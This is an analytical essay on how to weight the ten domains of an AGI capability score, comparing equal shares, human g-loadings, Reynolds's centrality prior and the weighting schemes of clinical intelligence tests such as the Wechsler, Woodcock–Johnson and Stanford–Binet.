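For any two given models, nobody needs a population or a correlation. Subtract model B's score from model A's in each domain and call the differences *d*₁ to *d*₁₀. A's lead over B is then

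*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*d*₁₀.

A model that is at least as good as its rival in every domain never falls behind, because neither the score differences nor the weights are negative. It is strictly ahead if any domain in which it is better carries some weight. Such a model is said to dominate its rival. GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 in the grades of Hendrycks and colleagues, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead.

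If one system scores higher than another in some domains and lower in others, their ranking can depend on the weights. The ranking flips between two sets of weights exactly when the weighted sum of the score differences changes sign. The two profiles below and the order of the domains are invented.

| Domain | Model A | Model B | Difference | Equal weight | Unequal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
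| 1 | 90 | 70 | +20 | 10% | 14% |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | +20 | 10% | 13% |
| 3 | 80 | 70 | +10 | 10% | 13% |
| 4 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 10% | 12% |
| 5 | 60 | 50 | +10 | 10% | 12% |
| 6 | 30 | 60 | −30 | 10% | 8% |
| 7 | 40 | 50 | −10 | 10% | 8% |
| 8 | 20 | 50 | −30 | 10% | 7% |
| 9 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10% | 7% |
| 10 | 30 | 50 | −20 | 10% | 6% |

With equal weights, B leads by 58 to 55. With the unequal weights, A leads by 61.3 to 59.9. The gap moves by 4.4 points, from 3 in B's favour to 1.4 in A's. If the weights moved gradually from the equal set to the unequal one, the order would flip about two thirds of the way along.

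The gap moves that much because every domain in which A is better gains weight and every domain in which A is worse loses some. If the same ten differences were assigned to the domains at random, the switch would typically move the gap by about 1.7 points, too little to undo B's lead. The ranking is therefore most likely to flip when the person choosing the weights and the developer who trained the model favour the same abilities.

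Domains 4 and 9 don't affect the order, because the two models have the same score in each. If both scored 0 in domain 4 instead of 70, both totals would fall by 7 points under equal weights and the gap would stay at 3. Giving domain 4 more weight wouldn't change the order either, if the extra weight were taken from the other nine in proportion to their weights. The lead would shrink but not reverse. If the extra weight came from domain 6 alone, A would gain, but only because domain 6 had lost weight. With a longer list of models, too, an ability that none of them has can lower all their scores without affecting their order.

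Switching from one set of weights to another can move a model's score by at most half the sum of the absolute weight differences, on a scale of 0 to 100. Going from equal shares to the unequal set changes the weights by 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 percentage points, 28 in total. Both sets sum to 100%, so the increases and the decreases each add up to 14 points. A model gains the most, 14 points, if it scores 100 in every domain whose weight rises and 0 in every other.

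Changing the weights can raise one model's score and lower another's, so the gap between them can change by up to twice as much as a single score can, 28 points here. A model that leads by more than 28 points with equal shares stays ahead under every weighting in this set, whatever the two models' profiles.

Real profiles rarely come near these extremes, so a model's own scores give a tighter limit. Switching weight sets can't move a model's total by more than the share of weight shifted between domains multiplied by the difference between the model's best and worst domain scores. Model B's scores run from 50 to 70, so the switch can move its total by at most 14% of 20, or 2.8 points. It actually moves by 1.9. Model A's scores run from 20 to 90, so its limit is 9.8 points, and its total moves by 6.3. The same calculation applies to the gap between the two models. Their domain-by-domain differences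 run from −30 to +20, so the gap can move by at most 7 points, and a lead larger than that would have kept this pair in the same order.

When three or more models are compared, one may be unable to rank first under any weights even if no single rival dominates it. Dawes counted eight undominated bullets in the Denver case, but McClelland found that only three could win with a weighted sum. The same can happen to an all-round AI model competing with specialists. Suppose one model scores 100 in the first five domains and 0 in the other five, a second does the reverse, and a third scores 45 in all ten. Neither specialist dominates the all-rounder, but one group of five domains always has at least half the total weight, so one specialist always scores at least 50 and beats the all-rounder.

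## What are g-loadings, and what weights do they give?

The unequal weights in the examples above, from 14% for the heaviest domain to 6% for the lightest, come from *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025). Reynolds proposes them as an alternative to equal shares and bases them mostly on *g*-loadings. He argues that some abilities reflect general intelligence more closely than others, so a score for general intelligence should count them for more. Whether that follows depends on what a *g*-loading measures, which is easiest to see by calculating one.

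### From test results to a loading

Suppose a psychologist gives a thousand people six tests, two each of reasoning, knowledge and speed, and finds that two tests of the same ability correlate at 0.64. A reasoning test correlates with a knowledge test at 0.461 and with a speed test at 0.346, and a knowledge test correlates with a speed test at 0.307.

Next she separates the abilities from the tests, because no test measures an ability perfectly. If the two reasoning tests have only reasoning in common, their correlation equals the product of their correlations with reasoning. If both tests are equally good, each must correlate with reasoning at 0.8, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Imperfect tests also weaken the correlations between different abilities, so she divides those by 0.64. The corrected correlations are 0.72 for reasoning and knowledge, 0.54 for reasoning and speed, and 0.48 for knowledge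 and speed.

She then assumes that the three abilities correlate only because each reflects *g*, so the correlation between two abilities is the product of their *g*-loadings. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.54 and dividing by 0.48 gives 0.81, the square of reasoning's loading, so reasoning has a *g*-loading of 0.9. Dividing 0.72 and 0.54 by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for knowledge and 0.6 for speed.

Psychologists call this a hierarchical factor model. The loadings can be calculated exactly for three abilities, but six abilities have fifteen correlations and only six loadings. Usually no set of loadings reproduces every correlation, so a computer searches for the set that comes closest. Each test also has a *g*-loading. A reasoning test with a loading of 0.8 on reasoning has a *g*-loading of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is lower than reasoning's 0.9 because the test measures reasoning imperfectly.

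Loadings don't add up to 100%, so a designer has to convert them into weights. Three ways of doing so give quite different results.

| Ability | *g*-loading | Proportional to loading | Proportional to squared loading | Best estimate of *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 39% | 45% | 60% |
| Knowledge | 0.8 | 35% | 35% | 28% |
| Speed | 0.6 | 26% | 20% | 12% |

An ability's squared loading is the proportion of its variance shared with *g*. The last column shows each loading divided by the proportion not shared with *g*. This standard formula from factor analysis gives the weights that estimate a person's *g* most accurately. Reynolds and the calculations below use weights proportional to the loadings, but the theory of *g* gives no particular reason to prefer those weights.

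### What two large studies found

*Beyond Individual Tests* (Caemmerer, 2017) pooled the results of 3,930 children and adolescents aged 6 to 16 on six intelligence tests, and grouped the parts of those tests into six broad abilities. No child took all six tests. Caemmerer, Scudder and colleagues (2024) used nearly the same sample in a paper on reading and writing, also called *Beyond Individual Tests*, and report that almost everyone took only two tests, sometimes one of intelligence and one of school achievement. The statistical model estimates the missing correlations using the tests that different groups had in common.

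McGrew analysed the scores of 1,618 Americans aged 14 to 19 on 46 tests from the third edition of the Woodcock–Johnson battery. He began the analysis with Carroll in May 2003, shortly before Carroll died, and completed it in 2022. The battery includes reading, writing and mathematics, which Caemmerer left out of her model of *g*.

The two studies disagree about reasoning. Caemmerer found that reasoning had a *g*-loading of 0.993 and could not be statistically distinguished from *g*. Her other loadings were 0.870 for visual processing, 0.806 for knowledge, 0.783 for long-term memory, 0.682 for working memory and 0.612 for speed. In McGrew's hierarchical model, reasoning had a loading of 0.83, the same as learning efficiency and lower than working memory (0.85), mathematics (0.88), reading and writing (0.88) and knowledge (0.89). He checked whether reasoning was identical to *g* and concluded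 that it was not.

The disagreement extends beyond these two studies. *More than just 1 g* describes two streams of research that give apparently contradictory answers on whether fluid reasoning or acquired knowledge is closer to *g*. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference between these two studies. Of McGrew's 46 tests, 18 measure general knowledge, reading, writing or mathematics, so his *g* may lean towards what people learn at school.

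McGrew's main text gives broad-ability loadings for only six abilities, excluding vision and speed, but he also gives a loading for each individual test. The next table averages these test loadings within each ability, so that both studies cover the same six abilities, and converts each study's loadings into shares.

| Broad ability | Loading, Caemmerer | Share | Average test loading, McGrew | Share |
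|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.99 | 20.9% | 0.73 | 20.0% |
| Visual processing | 0.87 | 18.3% | 0.41 | 11.4% |
| Knowledge | 0.81 | 17.0% | 0.76 | 21.0% |
| Long-term memory | 0.78 | 16.5% | 0.61 | 16.9% |
| Working memory | 0.68 | 14.4% | 0.66 | 18.3% |
| Speed | 0.61 | 12.9% | 0.45 | 12.4% |

One set of loadings is for abilities and the other is for single tests, so only the shares are roughly comparable. The two sets' shares are within a point of each other for reasoning, long-term memory and speed. They differ by about 4 points each for knowledge and working memory, and by 7 for vision.

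All of these weights are proportional shares. Applied to Caemmerer's loadings, the formula for the best estimate of *g* would give reasoning about 88% of the weight among her six abilities. If reasoning and *g* are the same thing, reasoning should get 100%, and an AGI score that followed *g* would become a reasoning test. That would defeat the purpose of a score meant to reward breadth, so a designer who uses proportional shares is already compromising between *g* and breadth.

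### Ten domain weights from one study

Of the two studies, only McGrew's covers all ten domains of the AGI score. Turning his loadings into domain weights takes several decisions that the data don't settle.

The first is which tests belong to which domain. The table below follows the labels in the test manual, although McGrew's analysis sometimes grouped the tests differently. For example, Number Series is a reasoning test in the manual but was grouped with the mathematics tests in the analysis. The table also keeps timed school tests, such as quick arithmetic, under reading and mathematics, although they partly measure speed.

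Caemmerer treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single factor, whereas McGrew separates learning efficiency from retrieval fluency. The table puts McGrew's three learning-efficiency tests (Memory for Names, Visual–Auditory Learning and Story Recall) under storage and his two retrieval-fluency tests under retrieval. Each domain's loading is the plain average of its tests' loadings, and its weight is proportional to that average.

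| Domain | Tests | Average *g*-loading | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 5 | 0.76 | 12.6% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 4 | 0.73 | 12.0% |
| Long-term memory storage | 3 | 0.70 | 11.5% |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 0.68 | 11.3% |
| Working memory | 5 | 0.66 | 11.0% |
| Mathematics | 3 | 0.62 | 10.2% |
| Auditory processing | 5 | 0.56 | 9.2% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 2 | 0.49 | 8.0% |
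| Speed | 4 | 0.45 | 7.4% |
| Visual processing | 5 | 0.41 | 6.8% |

These weights are fairly close to equal. Replacing equal weights of 10% with these shifts 8.6 percentage points of weight, so no system's AGI score can change by more than 8.6 points. Squared loadings would give a wider range, from 15.4% for general knowledge to 4.5% for vision.

The weight for storage depends heavily on how the tests are grouped and whether storage and retrieval count as one ability. McGrew's analysis grouped Story Recall with the knowledge tests, and grouped two visual tests, Picture Recognition and Visual Closure, with learning efficiency. Following those groupings lowers storage from 11.5% to 8.3%. If storage and retrieval are treated as a single ability, each gets 5.6% when they split one share, or 10.0% when each keeps a full share. The same 46 loadings can therefore justify weights from 5.6% to 11.5%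 for storage, the domain where GPT-5 scores zero.

The tests also don't closely match the AGI tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues test storage by, for example, asking a system for somebody's name the next day, but McGrew's analysis leaves out the delayed versions of its memory tests. Caemmerer included a few delayed tests, and one, on recalling objects, had the weakest link to long-term memory of any test in that group. A delay may therefore lower the *g*-loading of memory, even though the AGI score is meant to measure lasting memory. The AGI score's visual domain also includes generating video, which nobody in McGrew's sample had to do.

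### Reynolds's centrality prior

Reynolds compares two systems, one with excellent knowledge but no speed and one with excellent speed but no memory storage. Equal shares give both the same credit. He thinks this is wrong because a slow system can still learn and reason over time, whereas a system that can't retain anything can't build on its experience and lacks "something constitutive".

Reynolds bases this on an idea from the philosophy of science, the "homeostatic property cluster", which is a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. The standard example is a biological species, whose members share many traits because of common ancestry and reproduction, even though no single trait defines the species. Reynolds thinks human intelligence is similar. For instance, when stress weakens someone's working memory, they may compensate by relying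 on what they already know. On this view, the abilities that do most to hold the cluster together deserve the most weight.

Reynolds distinguishes three ways in which an ability can be central. Other abilities may depend on it, damage to it may harm the others, or improving it may make the others more durable. The direct way to measure the last two is to weaken or strengthen an ability and see what happens, and for people this is mostly unethical or impossible. He therefore starts from a centrality prior, meaning a provisional set of weights that later evidence should revise. The formula is

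*wᵢ* = *λg̃ᵢ* + (1 − *λ*)*s̃ᵢ*.

Here *g̃ᵢ* is domain *i*'s share of the total *g*-loading, and *s̃ᵢ* is its share of the structural values, which the evaluator chooses to express assumptions about which abilities depend on which. The mixing parameter *λ* sets how much the loadings count relative to the structural values. If a domain has 12% of the loadings and 16% of the structural values, its weight is 7.2 + 6.4 = 13.6% with *λ* = 0.6 and 10.8 + 1.6 = 12.4% with *λ* = 0.9.

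Reynolds lets *λ* vary between 0.6 and 0.9. He argues that above 0.9 the structural assumptions would hardly matter, and that below 0.6 they would count at least as much as decades of factor analysis, which he thinks is unjustified. In fact the loadings would still count for more at 0.55, but some lower limit is sensible if they are the better evidence.

As an illustration, he gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to general knowledge and mathematics, and 12% each to working memory and to reading and writing. Vision and hearing get 8% each, memory storage and memory retrieval get 7% each, and speed gets 6%. He says other research teams could defend different figures.

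He also advises evaluators to keep the equal-weight score and report it beside the centrality-prior score, with a range showing how the result changes as *λ* moves from 0.6 to 0.9. A difference of more than 10 points between the two scores is a sign of an uneven profile, and he considers equal weighting harmless if they are within 5 points. Compared with equal shares, his illustrative weights move 14 percentage points of the total from some domains to others. The two scores can therefore differ by more than 5 points only if a system's best and worst domains are at least 36 points apart, and by more than 10 only if they are at least 72 apart. Reporting both scores takes almost no extra work once the ten domain scores are available.

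The range is harder to produce than the advice suggests, because Reynolds lists neither the loadings nor the structural values behind his ten percentages and doesn't say which value of *λ* they use. Other evaluators can copy the percentages, but to calculate his range they would have to supply both sets of numbers themselves. This is a serious gap in a proposal whose main appeal is that it makes assumptions explicit.

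Eight of his ten percentages are within 2 points of the weights from McGrew's tests. The exceptions are mathematics, with 13% against 10.2%, and storage, with 7% against 11.5%.

### The weight for memory storage

Reynolds objects that equal shares treat a forgetful system and a slow one alike, but his own weights separate them by only one point. A system that scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in storage gets 90% with equal shares and 93% with his weights. If it scored 0 in speed instead, his weights would give it 94%. His weight for storage is also lower than the 10% that Hendrycks and colleagues give it, which is odd given his argument.

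Storage and retrieval probably have low weights because he treated long-term memory as one broad ability and divided its weight between them. He describes them as two parts of a single CHC factor, and together they have 14%, the same as reasoning. This would also explain why, in an invented example, he calls them "high-*g* domains" and hearing "peripheral", although hearing has a higher weight than either in his list.

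On this reading, he didn't mean to rank storage below hearing. But the score uses the ten separate weights, so a system with no storage loses only 7 points.

Raising the structural value for storage wouldn't easily fix this. If storage has 7% of the loadings, then to reach even an equal share of 10% it would need 14.5% of the structural values with *λ* = 0.6, and 37% with *λ* = 0.9. His argument that storage comes before other abilities can affect the score only through the structural values, which his formula limits to between 10% and 40% of the total.

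If storage is constitutive of general intelligence, a system without it isn't generally intelligent, however good it is at everything else. A weighted average can't express that, whether storage gets 7%, 10% or 20%. Reynolds addresses this separately with a proposed index of durable learning, in which an evaluator teaches a system new material and tests it again after one, three and seven days, each time in a fresh session. For his stricter regulatory categories, a system would need a high result on stability indices like this one as well as a high weighted score.

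### Should differences between people set the weights?

A *g*-loading describes how people's results vary together. If everybody in a sample has an ability to the same degree, their results don't vary, and the loading is undefined because the calculation divides zero by zero. For example, if a thousand adults all recognised every letter of the alphabet, a letter test would have no *g*-loading, even though none of them could read without that skill. The AGI score includes several tasks this simple.

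General Information, a test of factual knowledge, has a *g*-loading of 0.82, one of the highest in McGrew's analysis. This may be because people who reason well pick up more facts, rather than because knowing facts makes them better at everything else. Reynolds writes that the differences in loadings suggest a causal structure, but a correlation with *g* doesn't show which ability depends on which.

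Defenders of loadings can reply that psychologists' memory tests get harder until people fail, so the results vary and loadings can be calculated. This solves the technical problem, but the loadings then mostly reflect differences above the level that nearly everyone reaches, while the AGI score is largely about whether a system reaches ordinary adult performance at all. Reynolds concedes that loadings are only a stand-in for causal evidence, which is why his formula includes structural assumptions. For abilities that all healthy people share, the weights would have to come mostly from those assumptions, but the formula gives them at most 40% of the weight.

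### Do the loadings depend on the tests?

The two studies already suggest that they do. Vision ranks second among Caemmerer's six abilities, but visual tests have the lowest average loading of McGrew's ten domains. Part of this difference comes from comparing abilities with single tests, but reasoning also drops from first place to a tie for fifth among the abilities with published broad loadings.

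*Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests* (2013) examined five samples of between 83 and 200 children and adolescents, each of whom took at least two of six intelligence tests. The general factors from the different tests correlated strongly. This supports the common claim that different tests find the same *g*, and it is good evidence that a child who is high on *g* in one test will be high in another. But it doesn't show that each broad ability has the same loading in every test, and domain weights would be based on those loadings.

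The loadings also come from schoolchildren and teenagers, but the AGI score compares systems with an adult. Reynolds acknowledges that the appropriate weight for general knowledge varies with age and with how many culturally specific facts a test contains. Averaging over many studies would reduce the influence of any one test or age group, but evaluators would still have to decide which studies to include and how to match their tests to the ten domains.

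### Weights without *g*

Horn's followers, who don't accept *g* as an ability, would object to using g-loadings at all. Caemmerer's data give them some support. She fitted a model with no *g*, in which the six abilities correlate freely, and a statistical test showed that it fitted better than the hierarchical model. She says this is not unusual. The model without *g* has more to adjust, fifteen correlations instead of six loadings, and the general measures of fit are almost the same for both. For most pairs of abilities, *g* reproduces the correlation well. The largest error is for speed and long-term memory, where the loadings imply 0.48 and the actual correlation is 0.59.

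Network models go further and explain the positive manifold without a general ability. In one, mutualism, abilities help each other develop, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books. In another, process overlap theory, different tests draw on some of the same mental processes. Reynolds's view that mechanisms keep a cluster of abilities together fits these theories better than it fits a single underlying factor, yet at least 60% of the weight in his formula comes from *g*-loadings.

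His choice is more consistent than it looks, because a *g*-loading can be read as a measure of how closely an ability is connected to the others. Anyone who rejects *g* can calculate similar weights directly from the correlations. Averaging each ability's correlations with the other five in Caemmerer's data, and converting the averages into shares, gives 19.4% to reasoning, 17.7% to vision, 17.0% to long-term memory, 16.7% to knowledge, 15.1% to working memory and 14.1% to speed. Each share is within 1.5 percentage points of the one from *g*-loadings. So whether *g* is real matters little for proportional weights, but it matters a great deal for the formula that best estimates *g*, which would give most of the weight to reasoning.

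Network analysis can also test the structural assumptions. McGrew built two networks from the results of 670 teenagers with an average age of 16. Each link is the correlation that remains between two abilities after controlling for all the others. Reasoning was the most central ability in both networks. Working memory came second in the overall strength of its links, and speed came third.

The result for speed is a problem for Reynolds, who calls speed "downstream", meaning that it helps other abilities but doesn't enable them, and gives it his lowest weight. McGrew describes a well-supported theory of child development that puts speed first. As children grow, faster processing improves working memory, which improves reasoning, which helps them acquire knowledge. He cautions that his networks don't establish causes and that a one-way sequence is probably too simple. Still, the human evidence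 could justify a higher structural value for speed as easily as a lower one.

### Do human loadings apply to machines?

Nothing in these studies shows that they do, and the uneven training of AI models is a reason to doubt it.

*Defining Intelligence* describes AGI, by analogy with human intelligence, as a reflection of the variance shared by artificial systems' performances. On this approach, a researcher would find loadings for machines by testing many AI systems on the same tasks and repeating the steps above. These loadings could be misleading, though, because the general factor might mainly reflect which models are newer. And if every model in the sample scored 0 for storage, that ability would have no loading.

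Reynolds instead proposes experiments on AI systems, though he has not run any. A developer could limit how long a model reasons, or how much it can retain, and measure how far its other abilities fall. The developer could also improve one ability and see whether the others become more stable. Reynolds would add the results to his formula as a third term beside the loadings and the structural values.

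He predicts that if two models have equal reasoning scores but only one retains what it learns between sessions, the forgetful one will lose more of its reasoning when an evaluator retests both three days later in a fresh session. He accepts that his account of how reasoning and memory are related is wrong if it doesn't. But a language model whose parameters stay fixed starts every fresh session in the same state. If the original test also took place in a fresh session, a model with no lasting memory should reason as well after three days as it did before.

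## How do clinical intelligence tests weight abilities?

An evaluator who distrusts both equal shares and *g*-loadings could copy the weights that clinical psychologists already use. Psychologists test people with batteries, which are sets of short tests given one-on-one, and most batteries produce an overall score such as an IQ. The Wechsler, Woodcock–Johnson and Stanford–Binet batteries all now weight the tests in that score equally, but the abilities can still have unequal weights because some are measured by more tests than others.

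### Seven subtests in a Wechsler IQ

The Wechsler scales include the WISC-V for ages 6 to 16 and the WAIS-5 (2024) for ages 16 to 90. Both have ten main subtests, two for each of five abilities, but only seven count toward the full-scale IQ. The examiner converts each result into a scaled score, which has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 among people of the same age. The examiner then adds up the seven scaled scores and converts the sum into an IQ, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. In the example *WISC-V Score Report* from Wake Tech, an American college, a child's seven scores add up to 67, slightly below the average of 70, which gives an IQ of 97.

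Because the total is a plain sum, each subtest has one seventh of the weight.

| Ability | Subtests in the total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | Similarities, Vocabulary | 28.6% |
| Fluid reasoning | Matrix Reasoning, Figure Weights | 28.6% |
| Visual-spatial ability | Block Design | 14.3% |
| Working memory | Digit Span (WISC-V) or Digit Sequencing (WAIS-5) | 14.3% |
| Processing speed | Coding | 14.3% |

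Pauls and Daseking (2026) list these seven subtests for the WISC-V in *Structural validity of the German WISC-V beyond primary assessment*, and *Investigating the Structure of the French WISC–V (WISC–VFR) for Five Age Groups* matches each one to a CHC ability. The WAIS-5 list comes from Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, but Pearson confirms the number of subtests.

Using all ten subtests would have given each ability a 20% weight, but Pearson chose seven for the WAIS-5. In *Test framework, revision goals, and general practice issues*, Pearson says the seven-subtest total relates more closely to *g*, better predicts outcomes such as school achievement, is more sensitive to clinical conditions and keeps racial and ethnic differences in IQ smallest. It also argues that ten subtests would "greatly underemphasize" the importance of verbal and fluid ability. Pearson gives no figures for these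 claims, and the last argument assumes that those two abilities deserve extra weight. Some of the other reasons, such as reducing group differences, have no obvious equivalent for AI models. The seven-subtest total is also quicker, taking 45 minutes against about 60 for all ten, according to Pearson's *Measure more with WAIS-5*.

Verbal and fluid ability count double because Pearson chose two subtests for each. The subtests' *g*-loadings don't explain the double weight. In Pauls and Daseking's analysis of 1,466 German children and adolescents, the six subtests other than Coding had *g*-loadings between 0.65 and 0.70, and Digit Span, the only working memory test in the total, had the second highest. Weights proportional to those loadings would give the six subtests almost equal shares.

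Adding up subtests, rather than weighting abilities, has the advantage that the weights don't depend on how the subtests are grouped into abilities. Researchers disagree about whether the visual-spatial and fluid reasoning subtests measure two abilities or one. With equal shares for each ability, these subtests would make up 40% of the total if they measure two of five abilities, and 25% if they measure one of four. The Wechsler total gives them three sevenths, or 43%, either way.

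### From *g*-weights to equal weights in the Woodcock–Johnson

The Woodcock–Johnson is the battery that used to apply *g*-weights. Its fourth edition produced a score for general intellectual ability from seven tests, one for each of seven broad abilities (LaForte, McGrew and Schrank, 2014, *WJ IV Technical Abstract*). The weights came from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests that accounts for the largest share of the variance. If the tests are standardised, each weight is proportional to the test's correlation with that combination, so the publisher used much the same rule as an evaluator who makes domain weights proportional to *g*-loadings.

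The publisher calculated separate weights for 25 age groups, from a sample of 7,416 people. The table gives some of them, in per cent.

| Ability | Age 2 | Age 10 | Ages 20–29 | Age 80 and over | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 16 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Reasoning | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 17 |
| Auditory processing | 18 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| Working memory | 13 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 14 |
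| Long-term memory | 11 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Visual processing | 7 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Speed | 17 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

From age 8, no ability's weight varies by more than 3 points, which supports LaForte and colleagues' comment that the weights change little with age. In younger children, though, the speed test's weight falls from 17% to 11%, and the visual test's rises from 7% to 10%.

The fifth edition, published in 2025, abandoned these weights. LaForte, Dailey and McGrew (2025) report in *WJ V Technical Abstract* that, in a re-analysis of the fourth edition's data, *g*-weighted and equally weighted totals "correlate almost perfectly", so the extra calculation wasn't worth the trouble. The new total combines eight equally weighted tests. Seven of them each measure one broad ability. The eighth, Verbal Analogies, asks the person to complete statements like "A is to B as C is to…"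 and measures both reasoning and knowledge. It had the highest *g*-loading of any test in the new sample, with a median of 0.72 across age groups. LaForte and colleagues acknowledge that adding it puts more emphasis on reasoning and knowledge, which they want because they regard these as the most important parts of intelligence. If half of Verbal Analogies counts towards each, reasoning and knowledge each make up 18.75% of the total and the other five abilities 12.5% each.

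Dropping the *g*-weights therefore mattered less than changing the list of tests. Long-term memory rose from 12% to 25% of the total, because the new edition treats storing information and retrieving it fluently as two abilities with a test each. Auditory processing fell from 17%, the same as reasoning, to zero. LaForte and colleagues explain that it was removed because it was one of the less robust abilities in Carroll's original analyses, researchers in different disciplines share no framework for it, and users complained that people with poor auditory processing were getting low overall scores. The old 17% covered more than hearing, since part of that test asked people to think of words beginning with a given sound, which the new edition counts as retrieval fluency.

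The publisher also replaced the reasoning test, Number Series, with a test of visual patterns. In Number Series, the person finds the missing number in a sequence. Users and researchers had pointed out that the test could understate the general ability of people who struggle with mathematics.

### Five equal factors in the Stanford–Binet

Gale Roid designed the fifth edition of the Stanford–Binet (2003) around five factors: fluid reasoning, knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual-spatial processing and working memory. Each has one verbal and one nonverbal subtest. The full-scale IQ combines all ten subtests, and each factor counts for 20%. This is the closest clinical precedent for the equal shares of Hendrycks and colleagues, though it has five parts instead of ten.

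Like theirs, Roid's equal shares depend on which abilities he included. He left out processing speed, which makes up 14.3% of a Wechsler total and 12.5% of the current Woodcock–Johnson total. Quantitative reasoning makes up a fifth of the Stanford–Binet total but enters the Wechsler IQ only through Figure Weights, in which the person works out which shapes would balance a scale. Experienced test designers working from similar theories have therefore disagreed about whether some abilities belong in the total.

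### How much the weights change a person's score

LaForte and colleagues don't give a coefficient for "almost perfectly", but the formula for the correlation between two composites provides a rough check. If every pair of the seven tests correlated at 0.4, a total using the fourth edition's median weights would correlate with an equally weighted total at 0.997. The two totals would rank only about one in forty randomly chosen pairs of people in opposite orders. Even if the tests were uncorrelated, the totals would correlate at 0.98, because none of the weights is far from one seventh.

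Using a different battery changes people's scores much more. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* describes two studies in which the same people took two Wechsler scales, on average about four weeks apart. Among 186 adolescents and adults, IQs on the WAIS-5 and the WAIS-IV, which used ten subtests, correlated at 0.92. Among 98 sixteen-year-olds, IQs on the WISC-V and the WAIS-5 correlated at 0.87, although the two scales give each ability the same share. At 0.87, the two scales would rank about one pair of people in six in opposite orders.

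Some of that disagreement comes from day-to-day variation, and some from practice or differences between the tests. The correlation for the sixteen-year-olds is also imprecise, because there were only 98 of them, all the same age. Still, the gap between 0.997 and 0.87 is large, so for people, the choice of questions and the day of the test probably matter more than moderate changes in the weights.

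### Leaving out memory and speed

Clinicians sometimes report a second total, the General Ability Index (GAI), which leaves out the full-scale IQ's working memory and speed subtests and keeps the other five. Verbal comprehension and fluid reasoning each have 40% of the weight, and visual-spatial ability has 20%. Pearson uses only full-scale IQ subtests in the GAI so that clinicians can compare the two totals directly. A companion score, the Cognitive Proficiency Index, combines two working memory subtests and two speed subtests.

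According to Pauls and Daseking, psychologists introduced the GAI for earlier editions of the children's scale, to estimate general ability when weak working memory or slow processing might distort the IQ. They often used it when diagnosing learning disabilities. Examiners can diagnose these by comparing a child's general ability with her school achievement. If a child with a reading disorder also works slowly, her slowness lowers her IQ and narrows the gap between IQ and reading, so an examiner may miss the disorder.

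Pearson's sample *WISC-V Score Report* shows how much the choice of subtests can matter. The child's scaled scores are 18 for Similarities, 14 for Vocabulary, 17 for Block Design, 16 for Matrix Reasoning, 15 for Figure Weights, 7 for Digit Span and 4 for Coding. The seven scores average 13, one standard deviation above the mean for a single subtest. Without Digit Span and Coding, the average is 16, two standard deviations above the mean.

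The same report shows a problem with using one subtest per ability. The child scored at the 2nd percentile on Coding, which involves copying symbols that match numbers as fast as possible. On Symbol Search, the other main speed subtest, the child looked for a given symbol in a row of others and scored 16, at the 98th percentile. If the IQ used Symbol Search instead of Coding, the seven scores would average 14.7 instead of 13, even though the weight for speed would still be one seventh.

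For most children, the GAI and the IQ are very similar. If every pair of subtests correlated at 0.4, the two totals would correlate at about 0.97, partly because they share five subtests. Pauls and Daseking found the GAI so close to the IQ statistically that they advise caution in basing clinical decisions on it. They also mention earlier attempts to place the GAI and its companion index between the broad abilities and *g* in the hierarchy. The resulting factors were almost indistinguishable from *g*.

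The GAI makes sense when a clinician wants to see an ability that weak memory or slow processing hides. An AGI score is supposed to measure what a system can do with all its limitations, so a model's poor working memory is part of the result, even if a company argues that it hides excellent reasoning and should be left out. The changes to the Woodcock–Johnson raise the same difficulty, since its publisher removed the auditory and number tests from the total partly because they lowered the scores of people with specific weaknesses.

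### One total for an uneven profile

Clinicians also disagree about whether to interpret the overall score when a person's abilities are very uneven. *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, a study of the WAIS-5, notes that psychologists still debate the objection that an IQ can overgeneralise by combining very different abilities. For example, the child in Pearson's sample report scores 133 for verbal comprehension, 132 for visual-spatial ability, 131 for fluid reasoning, 94 for working memory and 100 for speed. The average is 118, which is at least 13 points from each of the child's scores.

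Profiles like this are unusual but not extremely rare. A gap of 39 points between verbal comprehension and working memory occurs in 2.5% of children of similar overall ability. Large gaps involving speed are more common, and 9% of these children score at least 33 points lower on speed than on verbal comprehension.

The opposing view is that only the total score deserves much confidence. *Exploratory Factor Analyses of the French WISC-V (WISC-VFR) for Five Age Groups* found that *g* accounted for the largest part of what the subtests had in common, and concluded that clinicians should interpret mainly, and probably only, the full-scale IQ. Pauls and Daseking found similar results for the German test. In their best hierarchical model, *g* accounted for about 70% of the variance that the subtests shared. They also calculated the share of variation in each ability score that is reliable and specific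 to that ability once *g* is removed. By a common convention, this share should be at least 0.5 before clinicians interpret the ability separately, and only speed reached it, at 0.51. They add that most attempts to diagnose conditions from the pattern of subtest scores have not found solid support.

These findings are a good reason to ignore small differences between a child's ability scores, which may well disappear if the child is retested. They are a weaker reason to ignore a 39-point gap, because they come from a whole sample in which such gaps are rare. The case for relying on the total is weaker still for AI models, whose profiles are usually uneven.

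### What the overall scores leave out

No version of these totals covers all ten domains of the AGI score. The Wechsler IQ covers five and has no test of reading, writing, school mathematics, long-term memory or auditory processing. The current Woodcock–Johnson total covers seven and leaves out reading and writing, mathematics and auditory processing.

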